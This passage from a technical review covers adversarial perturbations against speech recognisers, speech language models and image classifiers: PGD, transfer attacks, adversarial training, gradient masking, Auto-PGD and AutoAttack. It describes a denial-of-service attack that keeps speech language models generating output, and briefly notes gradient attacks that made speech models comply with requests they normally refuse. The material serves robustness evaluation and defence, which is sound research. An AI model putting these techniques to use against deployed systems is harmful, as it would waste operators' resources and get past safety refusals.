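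Later work found the same split between random and adversarial noise in a wider range of models. In *Speech Robust Bench*, Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) ran PGD on each recording at budgets between 10 and 40 dB and averaged the increase in word error rate. For English, the increase was 31 points for Wav2Vec2 large, 54 for Whisper large-v2, 62 for NVIDIA's Canary and about 70 for the largest versions of NVIDIA's Parakeet. These averages include noise at 10 dB, which anyone would hear, so they are not comparable with Olivier and Raj's figures. White noise almost reversed the order, with Wav2Vec2 large doing worst of the nine models in the main comparison and a Parakeet model doing best. Across all the models tested, the amount of training data had only a minor effect on robustness.

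### The ranking depends on the attack

In an earlier comparison, also from 2022, Olivier and Raj kept the training data nearly constant and varied the architecture. They tested seven recognisers on LibriSpeech. Two had an LSTM encoder, an older kind of network that reads its input in order, and two had a transformer encoder, the design behind Whisper. In each pair, one recogniser had an attention decoder and the other used the encoder alone, with CTC output. The other three were versions of Wav2Vec2, whose encoder learns from unlabelled speech before any training on transcripts.

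With 100 steps of untargeted PGD, the transformers were harder to attack than the LSTMs, and models with a decoder were harder to attack than encoders alone. The models ranked almost the same under l2 and l-infinity budgets. The targeted Carlini-Wagner attack reversed the order of transformers and LSTMs:

| Recogniser | Clean word error rate | Carlini-Wagner success rate | Carlini-Wagner SNR | Word error rate under genetic attack |
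|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with decoder | 5.0% | 66% | 14 dB | 25.5% |
| LSTM encoder alone | 6.2% | 91% | 23 dB | 24.3% |
| Transformer with decoder | 4.1% | 100% | 37 dB | 21.6% |
| Transformer encoder alone | 5.9% | 100% | 40 dB | 20.6% |
| Wav2Vec2, 100 hours of transcripts | 6.3% | 100% | 35 dB | 13.2% |
| Wav2Vec2, 960 hours of transcripts | 3.5% | 100% | 35 dB | 16.6% |
| Wav2Vec2 large, 960 hours | 2.9% | 100% | 32 dB | 11.1% |

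The Carlini-Wagner attack made the transformers produce the chosen sentence every time, with noise that few people would hear. A tester who had run only PGD would have missed this and recommended the transformers. Olivier and Raj suspect that the added depth of a decoder degrades the gradients that PGD relies on, and that the Carlini-Wagner objective is less affected by this. They found the reversal between transformers and LSTMs harder to explain. The attacks' different goals may be part of the reason, since PGD only had to cause errors while Carlini-Wagner had to produce a particular sentence.

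The attacks that did not use gradients were much weaker. The genetic attack keeps a population of perturbations and makes new ones from the most damaging. At an average of 20 dB, it added only 7 to 20 points to the word error rate. The Kenansville attack deletes the weakest frequencies in a recording without using the model, and it did little harm above 20 dB.

Shah and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about decoders, because CTC models in their benchmark withstood PGD better than models with an attention decoder. But their CTC models also differed from the others in size and training data. Olivier and Raj compared the same encoders with and without a decoder, so their result is better evidence about the decoder's effect, though they tested only two encoders.

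Some attacks are too weak to reveal differences in robustness between models. In *Decoding Deception*, Aravindhan, Govindarajulu and Shah (2025) applied FGSM, a one-step attack, to several recognisers. At their smallest perturbation budget, the word error rate rose from 5.60% to 5.66% for Whisper tiny, from 2.10% to 2.77% for a compressed version of Whisper large-v3, and from 3.28% to 3.89% for Wav2Vec2. They report an SNR of 35 dB for the Whisper models. At that SNR, Olivier and Raj's PGD attack raised Whisper tiny's word error rate to about 100%. The comparison is rough, because Aravindhan and colleagues perturbed Whisper's spectrogram rather than the waveform. Their results at larger budgets are hard to use, because multiplying the budget of a one-step sign attack by ten must lower the SNR by 20 dB, but their reported SNRs fall by only 9.5 dB.

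Speaker identifiers are just as exposed: the undefended model that Jati and colleagues tested failed almost completely under PGD.

### Speech language models

A speech language model can fail in more ways than a recogniser can. *Never Stop Speaking*, from August 2026, describes a denial-of-service attack that uses PGD to keep a model talking and so waste the operator's computing power. The attack could change each sample by at most 0.0001, or about 3 units on the 16-bit scale. For the earlier five-second example, that means an SNR of at least 54 dB, which makes this the quietest attack in this section. The attack counted as a success if the reply reached the limit of 1,024 tokens.

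| Model | Reply to clean audio | Reply with random noise | Reply under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-Audio | 198 tokens | 206 tokens | 942 tokens | 87% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 214 tokens | 211 tokens | 920 tokens | 84% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 187 tokens | 179 tokens | 913 tokens | 83% |

Most replies hit the limit and might have been longer without it. The models still answered the user, and the extra output was largely silence. A language model acting as judge gave the attacked replies 4.75 out of 5 for keeping the meaning and quality of the normal ones. A test that checked only whether the answers were right would therefore have missed this attack. MP3 compression and random noise of about the same size as the perturbation both weakened the attack, so it depends on the exact samples reaching the model.

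Other gradient attacks do change the answers. Hussain and colleagues' audio-only attack on VideoLLaMA2 combined several losses and reduced the model's accuracy on the AVQA benchmark from 95.6% to 3.9%. In *SpeechGuard*, gradient attacks made models comply with requests they would normally refuse.

### Do the perturbations work on other models?

In the tests so far, the attacker could compute the gradients of the model under attack. Without those gradients, an attack has to transfer from another model. In 2020, Abdullah and colleagues tested transfer between copies of DeepSpeech trained on the same data with the same settings. Only the random seed varied, and one copy shared the source model's seed. They ran 1,000 steps of targeted PGD on 98 recordings with nine target phrases. This produced 239,968 files (which they round to 250,000), each of which made the source model output the target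 with a confidence above 0.9. None of the files transferred to the other nine recognisers.

Abdullah and colleagues attribute the transfer failures to randomness in the graphics processors, which gives even two identical training runs different decision boundaries. But their test was also very strict. A file counted as transferring only if the second model transcribed it as the attacker's exact phrase, so a file that turned the transcript into nonsense counted as a failure. They did not report how many files produced nonsense.

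Another of their experiments, using the Carlini-Wagner attack, suggests that the choice of target greatly affected transfer. When the target was the model's second most likely transcript, 40% of the high-confidence examples transferred, compared with 31% when it was the third most likely. For low-confidence examples, which only just fool the source model, the figures were 6.5% and 3%.

Olivier and Raj's comparison of seven recognisers included transfer tests of both untargeted and targeted attacks. For untargeted PGD at 25 dB, a high word error rate means that the attack transferred, whereas for the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack, a low rate means that it transferred.

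| Source of the perturbation | Model under attack | PGD: error against the true text | Carlini-Wagner: error against the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder | LSTM with decoder (same encoder) | 121% | 86% |
| Transformer encoder | LSTM with decoder | 14% | 96% |
| LSTM encoder | Transformer with decoder | 34% | 108% |
| Wav2Vec2, 960 hours | Wav2Vec2, 100 hours | 80% | 48% |
| Wav2Vec2, 100 hours | Wav2Vec2, 960 hours | 84% | 61% |
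| Wav2Vec2, 960 hours | Wav2Vec2 large | 46% | 91% |
| Wav2Vec2 large | Wav2Vec2, 960 hours | 37% | 63% |

In the first row, the two models share an encoder, and PGD noise made on one ruins the other's transcripts. The targeted attack hardly transfers even between these two models. By Abdullah and colleagues' standard, this pair would count as showing no transfer.

The two smaller Wav2Vec2 models started from the same pretrained encoder, and even a targeted attack made on one partly works on the other. Olivier and Raj also attacked that encoder without using any transcripts, by pushing its output away from the original output. At 20 dB, the resulting noise gave the two fine-tuned models word error rates of 82% and 96%, while no other model went above 24%.

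PGD noise made on one speech model can also cause errors in another model with different weights. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks against ASR* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested untargeted attacks between two sizes of Whisper and three sizes of Speech2Text, another transformer recogniser. On LibriSpeech at 30 dB, PGD noise made on Whisper tiny raised Whisper base's word error rate from 4% to 44%, and noise made on base raised tiny's from 6% to 53%. The two Whisper models have the same design and training data, but their layers have different widths, so neither can be a copy of the other. Transfer between the two families was much weaker. For example, noise from the smallest Speech2Text model raised Whisper tiny's rate only to 13%. Babble, music and other ordinary noise at the same level had almost no effect on any of the five models.

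Plain PGD can understate how well an attack transfers between models. Gao and colleagues also tried a version that ignores the gradient wherever nobody is speaking. For attacks transferred between the medium and small Speech2Text models, this raised the word error rate from 40% to 66% at 30 dB.

The most important practical case is a company that fine-tunes a public recogniser and keeps the result private. Abdullah and colleagues suggested in 2020 that attacks might still transfer after fine-tuning, and Nafez and colleagues showed in 2026 that they do. They fine-tuned their four recognisers on about 30 hours of speech per language, then attacked the private copies with noise made on the public originals. The word error rates below are averages over the three languages.

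| Recogniser | Public model, clean | Public model, attacked | Fine-tuned copy, clean | Fine-tuned copy, same noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 25% | 143% | 16% | 93% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 23% | 148% | 16% | 83% |
| Wav2Vec2 (multilingual) | 28% | 115% | 18% | 100% |
| MMS-1B | 22% | 137% | 16% | 93% |

More fine-tuning barely helped: after 1,000 hours of Polish speech, the word error rate under attack was about 82%, 4 or 5 points lower than after 30 hours. Nafez and colleagues call the transferred attacks nearly as strong as white-box ones, but they did not report a white-box attack on the undefended fine-tuned copies, so the size of the gap is unknown. The gap matters little to an operator whose model has a word error rate of 93%, and keeping the fine-tuned weights secret does not protect the model.

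Perturbations still rarely transfer between different speech language models. In *Never Stop Speaking*, perturbations made on one of the three models worked on another only 7% to 13% of the time. That attack has a specific goal and a tiny perturbation budget, so a low rate would be expected from the earlier results.

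## The argument that robustness to PGD covers all gradient attacks

The undefended speech models above fail under PGD, so whether robustness to PGD extends to other attacks matters mainly for models trained to resist it. Mądry and colleagues introduced this kind of training for image classifiers in 2017. They argued in the same paper that a network robust to PGD should also be robust to other attacks that rely on gradients.

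### Training a network against PGD

Ordinary training looks for network weights $\theta$ that make the average loss on the training examples small. Mądry and colleagues instead minimise the average of the worst loss an attacker can cause:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, such as a norm ball, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation trains the model against it, which is called adversarial training. If the inner maximum is small enough for an input, no perturbation in $S$ causes an error on that input, whatever method the attacker uses. But this guarantee applies only to the true maximum, which is intractable to compute for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with PGD.

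In each round of training, they ran PGD from a random start on every example in a batch, then adjusted the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed examples. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on a pixel scale from 0 to 255.

It isn't obvious that this reduces the worst-case loss, because changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem addresses this problem for smooth losses. If a single perturbation $\delta^*$ gives the maximum, the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the ordinary loss with $\delta^*$ held fixed. The theorem's assumptions don't hold for real networks, because their activation functions have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. In the experiments, the loss under PGD still fell steadily during training.

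Robustness to one gradient attack does not generally imply robustness to another. When Mądry and colleagues trained a large CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples, it classified 95.1% of FGSM-perturbed images correctly but 0.0% of PGD-perturbed ones, because it had overfitted to the narrow range of perturbations that FGSM produces. The claim that robustness to PGD does extend to other gradient attacks therefore needs separate evidence.

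### Many maxima with nearly the same loss

The evidence comes from an experiment in which Mądry and colleagues looked for local maxima of the loss around five images from CIFAR-10 and five from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the l-infinity ball around each image and ran it until the loss stopped rising.

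For each image and network, PGD found many different perturbations that were almost equally damaging. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers, but the end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the directions to them were nearly at right angles. Along a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

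Mądry and colleagues conjecture that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input "will not find significantly better local maxima than PGD". They concede that there may be "some isolated maxima with much larger function value", but they expect gradient methods to have trouble finding them. They compare this to modern cryptography, which assumes that attackers have limited computing power and does not require that a break be impossible in principle.

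The 100,000 runs are strong evidence about PGD. If a fraction $p$ of the starting points led to a much better maximum, the chance of missing it in every run would be $(1-p)^{100{,}000}$, which is below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 0.003%. So if any of these ten images has a much better maximum, PGD would almost never find it. But every run maximized the same loss with the same update rule, so the runs are much weaker evidence about what a different gradient attack might find.

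### Attacks on the trained networks

Mądry and colleagues then attacked their adversarially trained networks in several ways. The MNIST budget was 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, one short run (40 steps for MNIST, 7 for CIFAR-10) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| PGD on the Carlini-Wagner loss (40 and 30 steps) | 94.0% | 46.8% |
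| Strongest PGD (100 steps with 20 restarts; 20 steps) | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| Strongest attack transferred from another network | 95.4% | 64.2% |

No other attack did more damage than PGD, as the conjecture predicts. But the test was narrower than it appears from the table. The Carlini-Wagner row uses PGD to optimise a Carlini-Wagner margin, not the search for the smallest change described earlier, so every direct attack in the table is either PGD or its one-step predecessor.

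On MNIST, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 89.3% when PGD used more steps and restarts. The short run caused errors on 5.6% of the images and the larger search on 9.5%, so the short run missed about two in five of the vulnerable images that the larger search found. This is compatible with tightly clustered losses. If the highest loss an attack can reach on an image is close to the point where the answer changes, small differences between runs decide whether the attack succeeds. Even if the conjecture is true, surviving a single run of PGD is weak evidence of robustness. Żelasko and colleagues' seven-step attack on speech recognisers searched even less than the short MNIST run.

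Other researchers have tested the conjecture on a network they did not build. *mnist challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) was a public contest in which anyone could submit attacks on an MNIST network trained against PGD. A single 100-step run of PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 92.52%, and 50 restarts reduced it to 89.62%. After almost four years of attempts, the best entry of any kind, from August 2021, reduced it to 88.00%, only 1.6 points lower than PGD with restarts.

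Well-tuned PGD comes even closer to the best entry. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) reduced the same network's accuracy to 88.21% with ordinary PGD by tuning the optimiser, the step size and the loss. For this network, the conjecture holds up very well if "PGD" means tuned PGD with many restarts, but less well for PGD as people usually run it. Gowal and colleagues found that the common settings (sign steps, cross-entropy and a fixed step of about a tenth of the budget) were suboptimal on every image model and dataset they tried. They usually start with the Adam optimiser, a step size that shrinks during the run, and a margin loss.

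### Four conditions

The step from "this model survives PGD" to "this model survives another gradient attack" depends on four conditions:

1. Same allowed set: PGD may use any perturbation that the other attack may use.
2. Same goal: whenever the other attack succeeds, the loss that PGD maximises is at least some known level $\tau$.
3. Near-best search: within the allowed set, no gradient attack reaches a loss more than a small amount $\eta$ above the highest loss that PGD finds.
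4. True gradients: PGD uses the loss and gradients of the deployed system, including any processing before or after the network.

If all four hold, the conclusion follows. Let $P$ be the highest loss that PGD finds for a recording $x$, and suppose that $P + \eta < \tau$. Now suppose that another gradient attack succeeds with a perturbation $\delta$. Because the goal is the same and the loss is that of the deployed system, $L(x+\delta) \geq \tau$. Because $\delta$ is in PGD's allowed set and PGD's search is near the best, $L(x+\delta) \leq P + \eta$. Together these give

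$$\tau \leq L(x+\delta) \leq P + \eta < \tau,$$

which is impossible, so the other attack fails. The share of recordings with $P + \eta < \tau$ is therefore a lower bound on the model's accuracy under any gradient attack that meets the conditions.

The proof requires a safety margin, $\eta$, which testers seldom report. If PGD fails on a recording but brings the loss within $\eta$ of $\tau$, the lowest loss at which an error can occur, another attack may succeed. How much the proof leaves uncovered depends on the loss function. With cross-entropy, an error means that some other speaker is at least as probable as the true one, so the true speaker's probability is at most 50% and $\tau$ is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. But a model that chooses among 251 speakers, like the one Jati and colleagues tested, can answer correctly when the true speaker's probability is just above 1/251, where the loss is 5.5.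 A tester who only counts correct answers will call such a recording robust, although the proof does not cover it.

A margin loss, the highest score among the other speakers minus the true speaker's score, avoids most of this problem. It is negative when the model identifies the speaker correctly and positive when it doesn't, so $\tau$ is zero and only recordings whose loss is within $\eta$ of zero remain in doubt.

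A tester can compare the two attacks' allowed perturbations, goals and gradient sources by reading how they work. That PGD finds a perturbation close to the best one allowed is a conjecture. A much better attack would refute it for a given model, but repeated failures to find one wouldn't prove it.

### How each condition can fail

The argument requires both attacks to search the same allowed set, and doubling the budget violates that condition. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, against PGD with a budget of 0.1. The network classified 73.0% of images correctly under PGD at that budget but only 8.4% at 0.2. Changing the norm also changes the allowed set. For example, a single loud click can fit in an l2 ball but exceed the limit per sample.

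Two attackers who want the same kind of error can still optimise different objectives. Suppose a model chooses among three speakers. One perturbation leaves the true speaker at 45% and puts both rivals at 27.5%. Another leaves the true speaker at 48% and puts one rival at 52%. The cross-entropy loss is 0.80 for the first and 0.73 for the second. A perfect maximiser of cross-entropy would therefore choose the first, and the model would still name the right speaker. An attack on the margin would choose the second and cause an error.

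Attack goals can differ much more with speech language models, which is why Hussain and colleagues changed far more of VideoLLaMA2's answers by attacking the audio encoder's output than by raising the loss on the correct answer.

PGD can miss a successful attack even on a very simple model. Gowal and colleagues give an example with one input and three classes, shown here with illustrative numbers. Let $u$ be the change to one audio sample in thousandths, between −2 and 2. Speaker B's score minus the true speaker's score is $-1 + 0.4u$, and for speaker C the difference is $-1 - 0.6u$. PGD increases whichever difference is larger. If it starts at a positive $u$, it moves to $u = 2$, where B is still 0.2 below the true speaker and the attack fails. If it starts at a negative $u$, it moves to $u = -2$, where C is 0.2 above the true speaker and the attack succeeds. One random start succeeds half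 the time, and at least one of two random starts succeeds 75% of the time. A gradient attack that increases only C's difference always succeeds.

Gowal and colleagues also tested PGD on a million randomly generated linear classifiers with three classes. With two starts, PGD found an error in 96.2% of the cases where one existed, and in 92.4% of those where the attacker could reach only one wrong class. With more classes, PGD did worse as the number of reachable wrong classes fell. An attacker can reach few wrong classes on a good classifier, so PGD is weakest on the models that most need careful testing.

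*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger failure. Zou and colleagues trained an image classifier by reinforcement learning, in which the network guesses a class and receives a reward if the guess is right. After 250 steps of PGD, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 55.8%, compared with 5.0% for a network of the same design with ordinary training. They then ran PGD on the ordinary network and gave the resulting images to the reinforcement-learning network, whose accuracy fell to 8.3%. PGD on the network's own gradients had therefore missed a damaging perturbation for at least 47% of the test images.

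Zou and colleagues trace the failure to small gradients that kept changing direction. On the reinforcement-learning network, each gradient tended to point partly against the one before it, so the steps undid each other. A stronger gradient search from AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, reduced the network's advantage over the ordinary one to about one point.

In Mądry and colleagues' tests, attacks transferred from another model were weaker than direct ones, as expected when PGD searches well. If a transferred attack does more damage than PGD run on the model itself, the tester should not trust the PGD result.

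The remaining condition, that PGD uses true gradients, fails when a tester attacks only part of the system. Suppose a product replaces both samples in each neighbouring pair with their average before passing them to a recogniser, and the recogniser's loss rises by $3u_1 - u_2$ when its two input samples change by $u_1$ and $u_2$ thousandths. A tester who runs PGD on the recogniser alone, with a budget of 2 thousandths, raises the first sample by 2 and lowers the second by 2. The averaging cancels these changes, so the product seems robust. An attacker who includes the averaging in the gradient calculation raises both samples by 2. The averaging preserves these changes, and the loss rises by 4.

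### Can a tester confirm that PGD searched well?

The available theory on how well PGD maximizes the loss applies to a very limited setting. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2020) proves that PGD quickly gets close to a local maximum of the loss for a two-layer network with a smooth activation function, squared-error loss and weights still at their random initial values. The attack uses an l2 ball and plain gradient steps instead of sign steps. For $d$ inputs and $m$ hidden units, the proof requires $m$ to be at least of order $d^{5/2}$ and the radius of the ball to be at most of order $1/(\log m)^2$. With high probability, PGD with a small step size $\eta_s$ then comes within a distance of order $\sqrt{\eta_s}$ of a local maximum after on the order of $1/\eta_s^2$ steps.

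The proof works because the gradient barely changes direction in such a small ball. The gradient never vanishes inside the ball, so each step makes progress until the perturbation reaches the surface. There, PGD can stop only where the gradient is perpendicular to the surface. Deng and colleagues show that none of these points is a saddle point, and that PGD avoids the ones where the loss is lowest.

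Reaching a local maximum is not enough for near-best search, because there may be a better maximum elsewhere. But Deng and colleagues show that the surface has only one local maximum for even smaller balls. PGD then finds the worst perturbation, so the conjecture is true in this setting.

Speech models are far narrower than the theorem requires. For a five-second recording with 80,000 samples, $d^{5/2}$ is about 1.8 trillion hidden units, before multiplying by the theorem's unspecified constant. The theorem also covers only untrained networks. Deng and colleagues expect the loss landscape to become very complicated later in training. In their MNIST experiments, it was much harder for PGD to leave low-loss regions after many epochs of adversarial training.

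Another approach is to examine the path PGD takes. Durgule recorded 20-step PGD paths on 3,000 images per network and concludes that loss curves do not measure robustness, although a curve that rises smoothly and levels off may look like a sign of a thorough search. The study compared the network trained at a budget of 0.1 with one trained at 0.2. Their average final losses were similar, at 0.39 and 0.44 (Durgule doesn't specify which is which), but their accuracies under PGD at a budget of 0.2 were 8.4% and 68.2%. Durgule also concludes that the number of steps before the first error separates the networks more clearly.

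The data do not support this conclusion, because the comparison mixes two budgets. Durgule recorded the loss curves at a budget of 0.1, where the two networks have almost the same accuracy (73.0% and 75.3%), so their curves should look similar. The claim about the number of steps has the same problem. At a budget of 0.1, about 85% and 89% of the originally correct images are still classified correctly after the full attack, so the two distributions cannot differ much.

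Durgule's measurements of gradient direction are more useful. At the first step, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients (1 means no change in direction) was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the network trained at 0.2. The network with the less stable gradients was also more robust under PGD, especially at the larger budget. Zou and colleagues' classifier also had unstable gradients, but in that case they hid its weakness. Unstable gradients alone therefore do not show whether a model is robust or PGD is searching badly. Durgule tested only one small architecture on one dataset and used no attack other than PGD.

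### How the conjecture became a fact

Some later papers preserve the original caution. *AuxBlocks* (2019) says that Mądry and colleagues "conjectured" the idea, and *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) says that they "argue" it. Others present the idea as established. Liu and Tsang (2020), in *Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients*, write that PGD "is shown to be the universal first-order adversary" and that a network trained on it is robust to any first-order attack.

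Liu and Tsang's own results contradict this argument. They replaced the sign of the gradient with a rounded version of the gradient, which keeps some information about which pixels matter most, and added this to an existing gradient attack. With 50 restarts each, their attack reduced the MNIST challenge network's accuracy to 88.35%, compared with 89.49% for PGD. The gap of about one point is consistent with the conjecture that other methods won't do significantly better than PGD, but not with the claim that robustness to PGD means robustness to every first-order attack.

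Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, credit Mądry and colleagues with the stronger claim that PGD is "capable of finding the worst-case perturbation". The conjecture by Mądry and colleagues compares PGD only with other gradient methods, and the caveat about isolated maxima allows for worse perturbations that no gradient method finds. Fox and colleagues then use PGD alone to compare the robustness of two vision-language models.

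Mądry and colleagues are partly responsible for the stronger readings, because they write elsewhere in their paper that a network robust to PGD will withstand "a wide range of attacks that encompasses all current approaches". The inference has since spread to speech research, where the case for SPIRIT, a defence for speech language models, relies on it.

The inference can also be used to justify a test that breaks one of its conditions. In *Adaptive Modeling Against Adversarial Attacks*, Yan and Ng (2021) write that models robust to PGD "should be robust to all" attacks that use first-order information, and evaluate their defence with PGD only. The defence briefly retrains the network for each incoming image, using training images from the network's top two predicted classes. On CIFAR-10, the defence raised one network's accuracy under PGD from 46.8% to 64.5%.

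But Yan and Ng made the perturbed images using the network before it was retrained, then tested the retrained network on those images. The attack never used the retrained network's gradients, so it doesn't meet the condition of using true gradients. The 64.5% is the accuracy under an attack transferred from an earlier version of the network, and an attacker who accounts for the retraining might reduce it further.

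## Stronger searches within the same norm ball

The most direct way to check how well PGD searches is to run a better search on the same network with the same perturbation budget. Croce and Hein (2020) did this for more than 50 image classifiers in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They found two faults in standard PGD. Its fixed step size can keep it from reaching the highest loss in the ball, and the cross-entropy loss it usually maximises can lead to the wrong perturbation or leave no gradient to follow. For networks trained against PGD itself, a better search lowered the measured accuracy by only one or two percentage points. For some other defences, it removed nearly all of the apparent robustness.

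### A step size that adapts

With a fixed step size, PGD can oscillate around a maximum without reaching it. Suppose the loss depends on a single audio sample and is highest when that sample is raised by 0.7 thousandths. Sign steps of 1 thousandth move the change back and forth between 0 and 1 thousandth. If the attacker halves the step and resumes from the best point so far, the change becomes 0.5 thousandths, and after another halving it becomes 0.75.

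No fixed step size suits every network. Croce and Hein ran PGD with steps of a tenth of the budget and with steps of twice the budget. The small steps worked better on one classifier, leaving an accuracy of 44.5% compared with 48.8%, but the large steps worked better on another, leaving 62.5% compared with 71.7%. Running PGD for longer did not solve the problem. In runs of 1,000 iterations on four robust networks, the loss soon levelled off below the value that an adaptive step size reached. Targeted attacks on transcripts may behave differently, since Das and Chau's attack was still improving after 2,000 steps, each a fortieth of the budget.

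Auto-PGD, Croce and Hein's replacement, starts with large steps to explore the ball and shrinks them when progress stalls. Each update has two parts. With $\eta$ for the current step size and $g^{(k)}$ for the gradient at $x^{(k)}$, the attack first computes an ordinary PGD step,

$$z^{(k+1)} = \Pi\big(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g^{(k)})\big),$$

and then combines it with the previous move:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\big(x^{(k)} + 0.75\,(z^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}) + 0.25\,(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\big).$$

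The last term is the momentum. It matters most early on, when $\eta$ is twice the budget and an ordinary step is large enough to move a sample from one limit to the other. With a budget of 0.002, if a sample has just moved from 0 to 0.002 and its gradient then turns negative, plain PGD with this step size would send it to −0.002. Auto-PGD sends it to −0.0005, because it weights the new step by three-quarters and the momentum still pushes the sample upwards.

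The attack reviews its progress at checkpoints, which come closer together as the run goes on. In a run of 100 iterations they fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

1. Fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The attack did not halve the step at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

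The second condition catches cycles in which the loss rises slowly over many steps and then drops in one. The first condition would miss these cycles because most of their steps raise the loss. After each halving, the attack continues from the best point it has found. If the attack halves the step size at all eight checkpoints, the step size shrinks from twice the budget to 1/128 of the budget.

The tester chooses only the number of iterations. A run with more iterations spends longer exploring, so its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher.

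### Confident models and vanishing gradients

The fault in the cross-entropy loss shows up when a network is very sure of its answer. Let $z_i$ be the score (logit) of class $i$, $p_i$ its probability, and $y$ the correct class. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j\neq y} p_j\,\nabla_x z_j - (1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y.$$

The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to $1-p_y$, so every term shrinks as the network becomes more confident. If a speaker identifier gives three speakers the scores 10, 2 and 1, and the first is correct, then $1-p_y$ is about 0.0005. A small gradient is harmless in exact arithmetic, because the sign step ignores the gradient's size.

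Multiplying all the network's scores by ten changes them to 100, 20 and 10 here, but doesn't change the network's decision on any recording. However, $1-p_y$ is now about $2\times10^{-35}$. Single-precision numbers keep only about seven significant digits, so the computer rounds $p_y$ to exactly 1 and the factor $1-p_y$ to exactly 0. The other speakers' probabilities are tiny but still nonzero, though further multiplications on the way back to the input can reduce them below about $10^{-45}$, the smallest positive number in this format. Where the gradient becomes zero, its sign is also zero, so PGD doesn't change that sample.

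This is a form of gradient masking, in which the model has adversarial inputs but its gradients are useless for finding them. Croce and Hein demonstrated it on a CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% accuracy on clean images. The computed gradient was zero for almost every pixel, and 100 steps of PGD barely reduced the accuracy. Dividing the scores by a constant, which doesn't change the network's decisions, made the same attack far more effective. In their main comparison, all six versions of PGD with cross-entropy left this network at 78.9% accuracy. Auto-PGD gave the same result, because a better step size can't help when there is no gradient. PGD on the Carlini-Wagner margin reduced the accuracy to about 40%.

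A tester can check for this problem with little computation by counting the zeros in the gradient, or by dividing the scores by 10 or 1,000 and repeating the attack.

### A loss that ignores scale

The Carlini-Wagner margin avoids the vanishing factor, but it still depends on the scale of the scores. It is −8 in the example with three speakers and −80 after the multiplication by ten. Croce and Hein wanted a loss that depends only on what affects the decision, and proposed the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

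$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = \frac{r - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $r$ is the highest score of any wrong class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. For the scores 10, 2 and 1 this gives −8/9, and for 100, 20 and 10 it gives −80/90, which is the same. Adding a constant to all the scores changes nothing either. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the answer is correct, and it is positive only when the answer is wrong.

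The targeted version replaces the best rival with a chosen rival $t$:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x,y) = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)})}.$$

The fourth-highest score prevents the gradient from vanishing when the chosen rival is in third place. If the denominator were still $z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}$, it would be equal in size to the numerator, and the loss would be stuck at −1.

Croce and Hein compared the DLR loss with the Carlini-Wagner margin loss on each network, taking the best result for each loss over all versions of PGD. Attacks using the margin loss left the network's accuracy up to 21 percentage points higher than attacks using the DLR loss, and never more than 5 points lower.

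Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, doubt that the rescaling explains the improvement. They tried seven ways of rescaling the scores in a targeted attack, and leaving them unscaled worked best. With 20 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 48.3% using cross-entropy and 49.1% using the margin over the incorrect class that scored highest at each step. Targeting the incorrect classes separately and keeping the best result raised it to 51.4%. The three methods ranked in the same order on three other datasets.

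That fits the earlier example from Gowal and colleagues, in which PGD raised speaker B's score although only speaker C's could exceed the true speaker's. Running the attack separately for each rival avoids this problem because one run targets speaker C. The two papers can both be right, since rescaling helps the attack on networks with extreme scores, while the separate runs account for most of the improvement on ordinary networks.

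### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined two versions of Auto-PGD with two existing attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack. It uses the same settings for every network, so nobody has to tune it.

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy makes one run of 100 iterations.
- Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR makes nine runs of 100 iterations, one for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
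- FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. It treats the boundary between the true class and a rival as flat and moves towards it, with nine rivals in turn.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes up to 5,000 queries, changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help.

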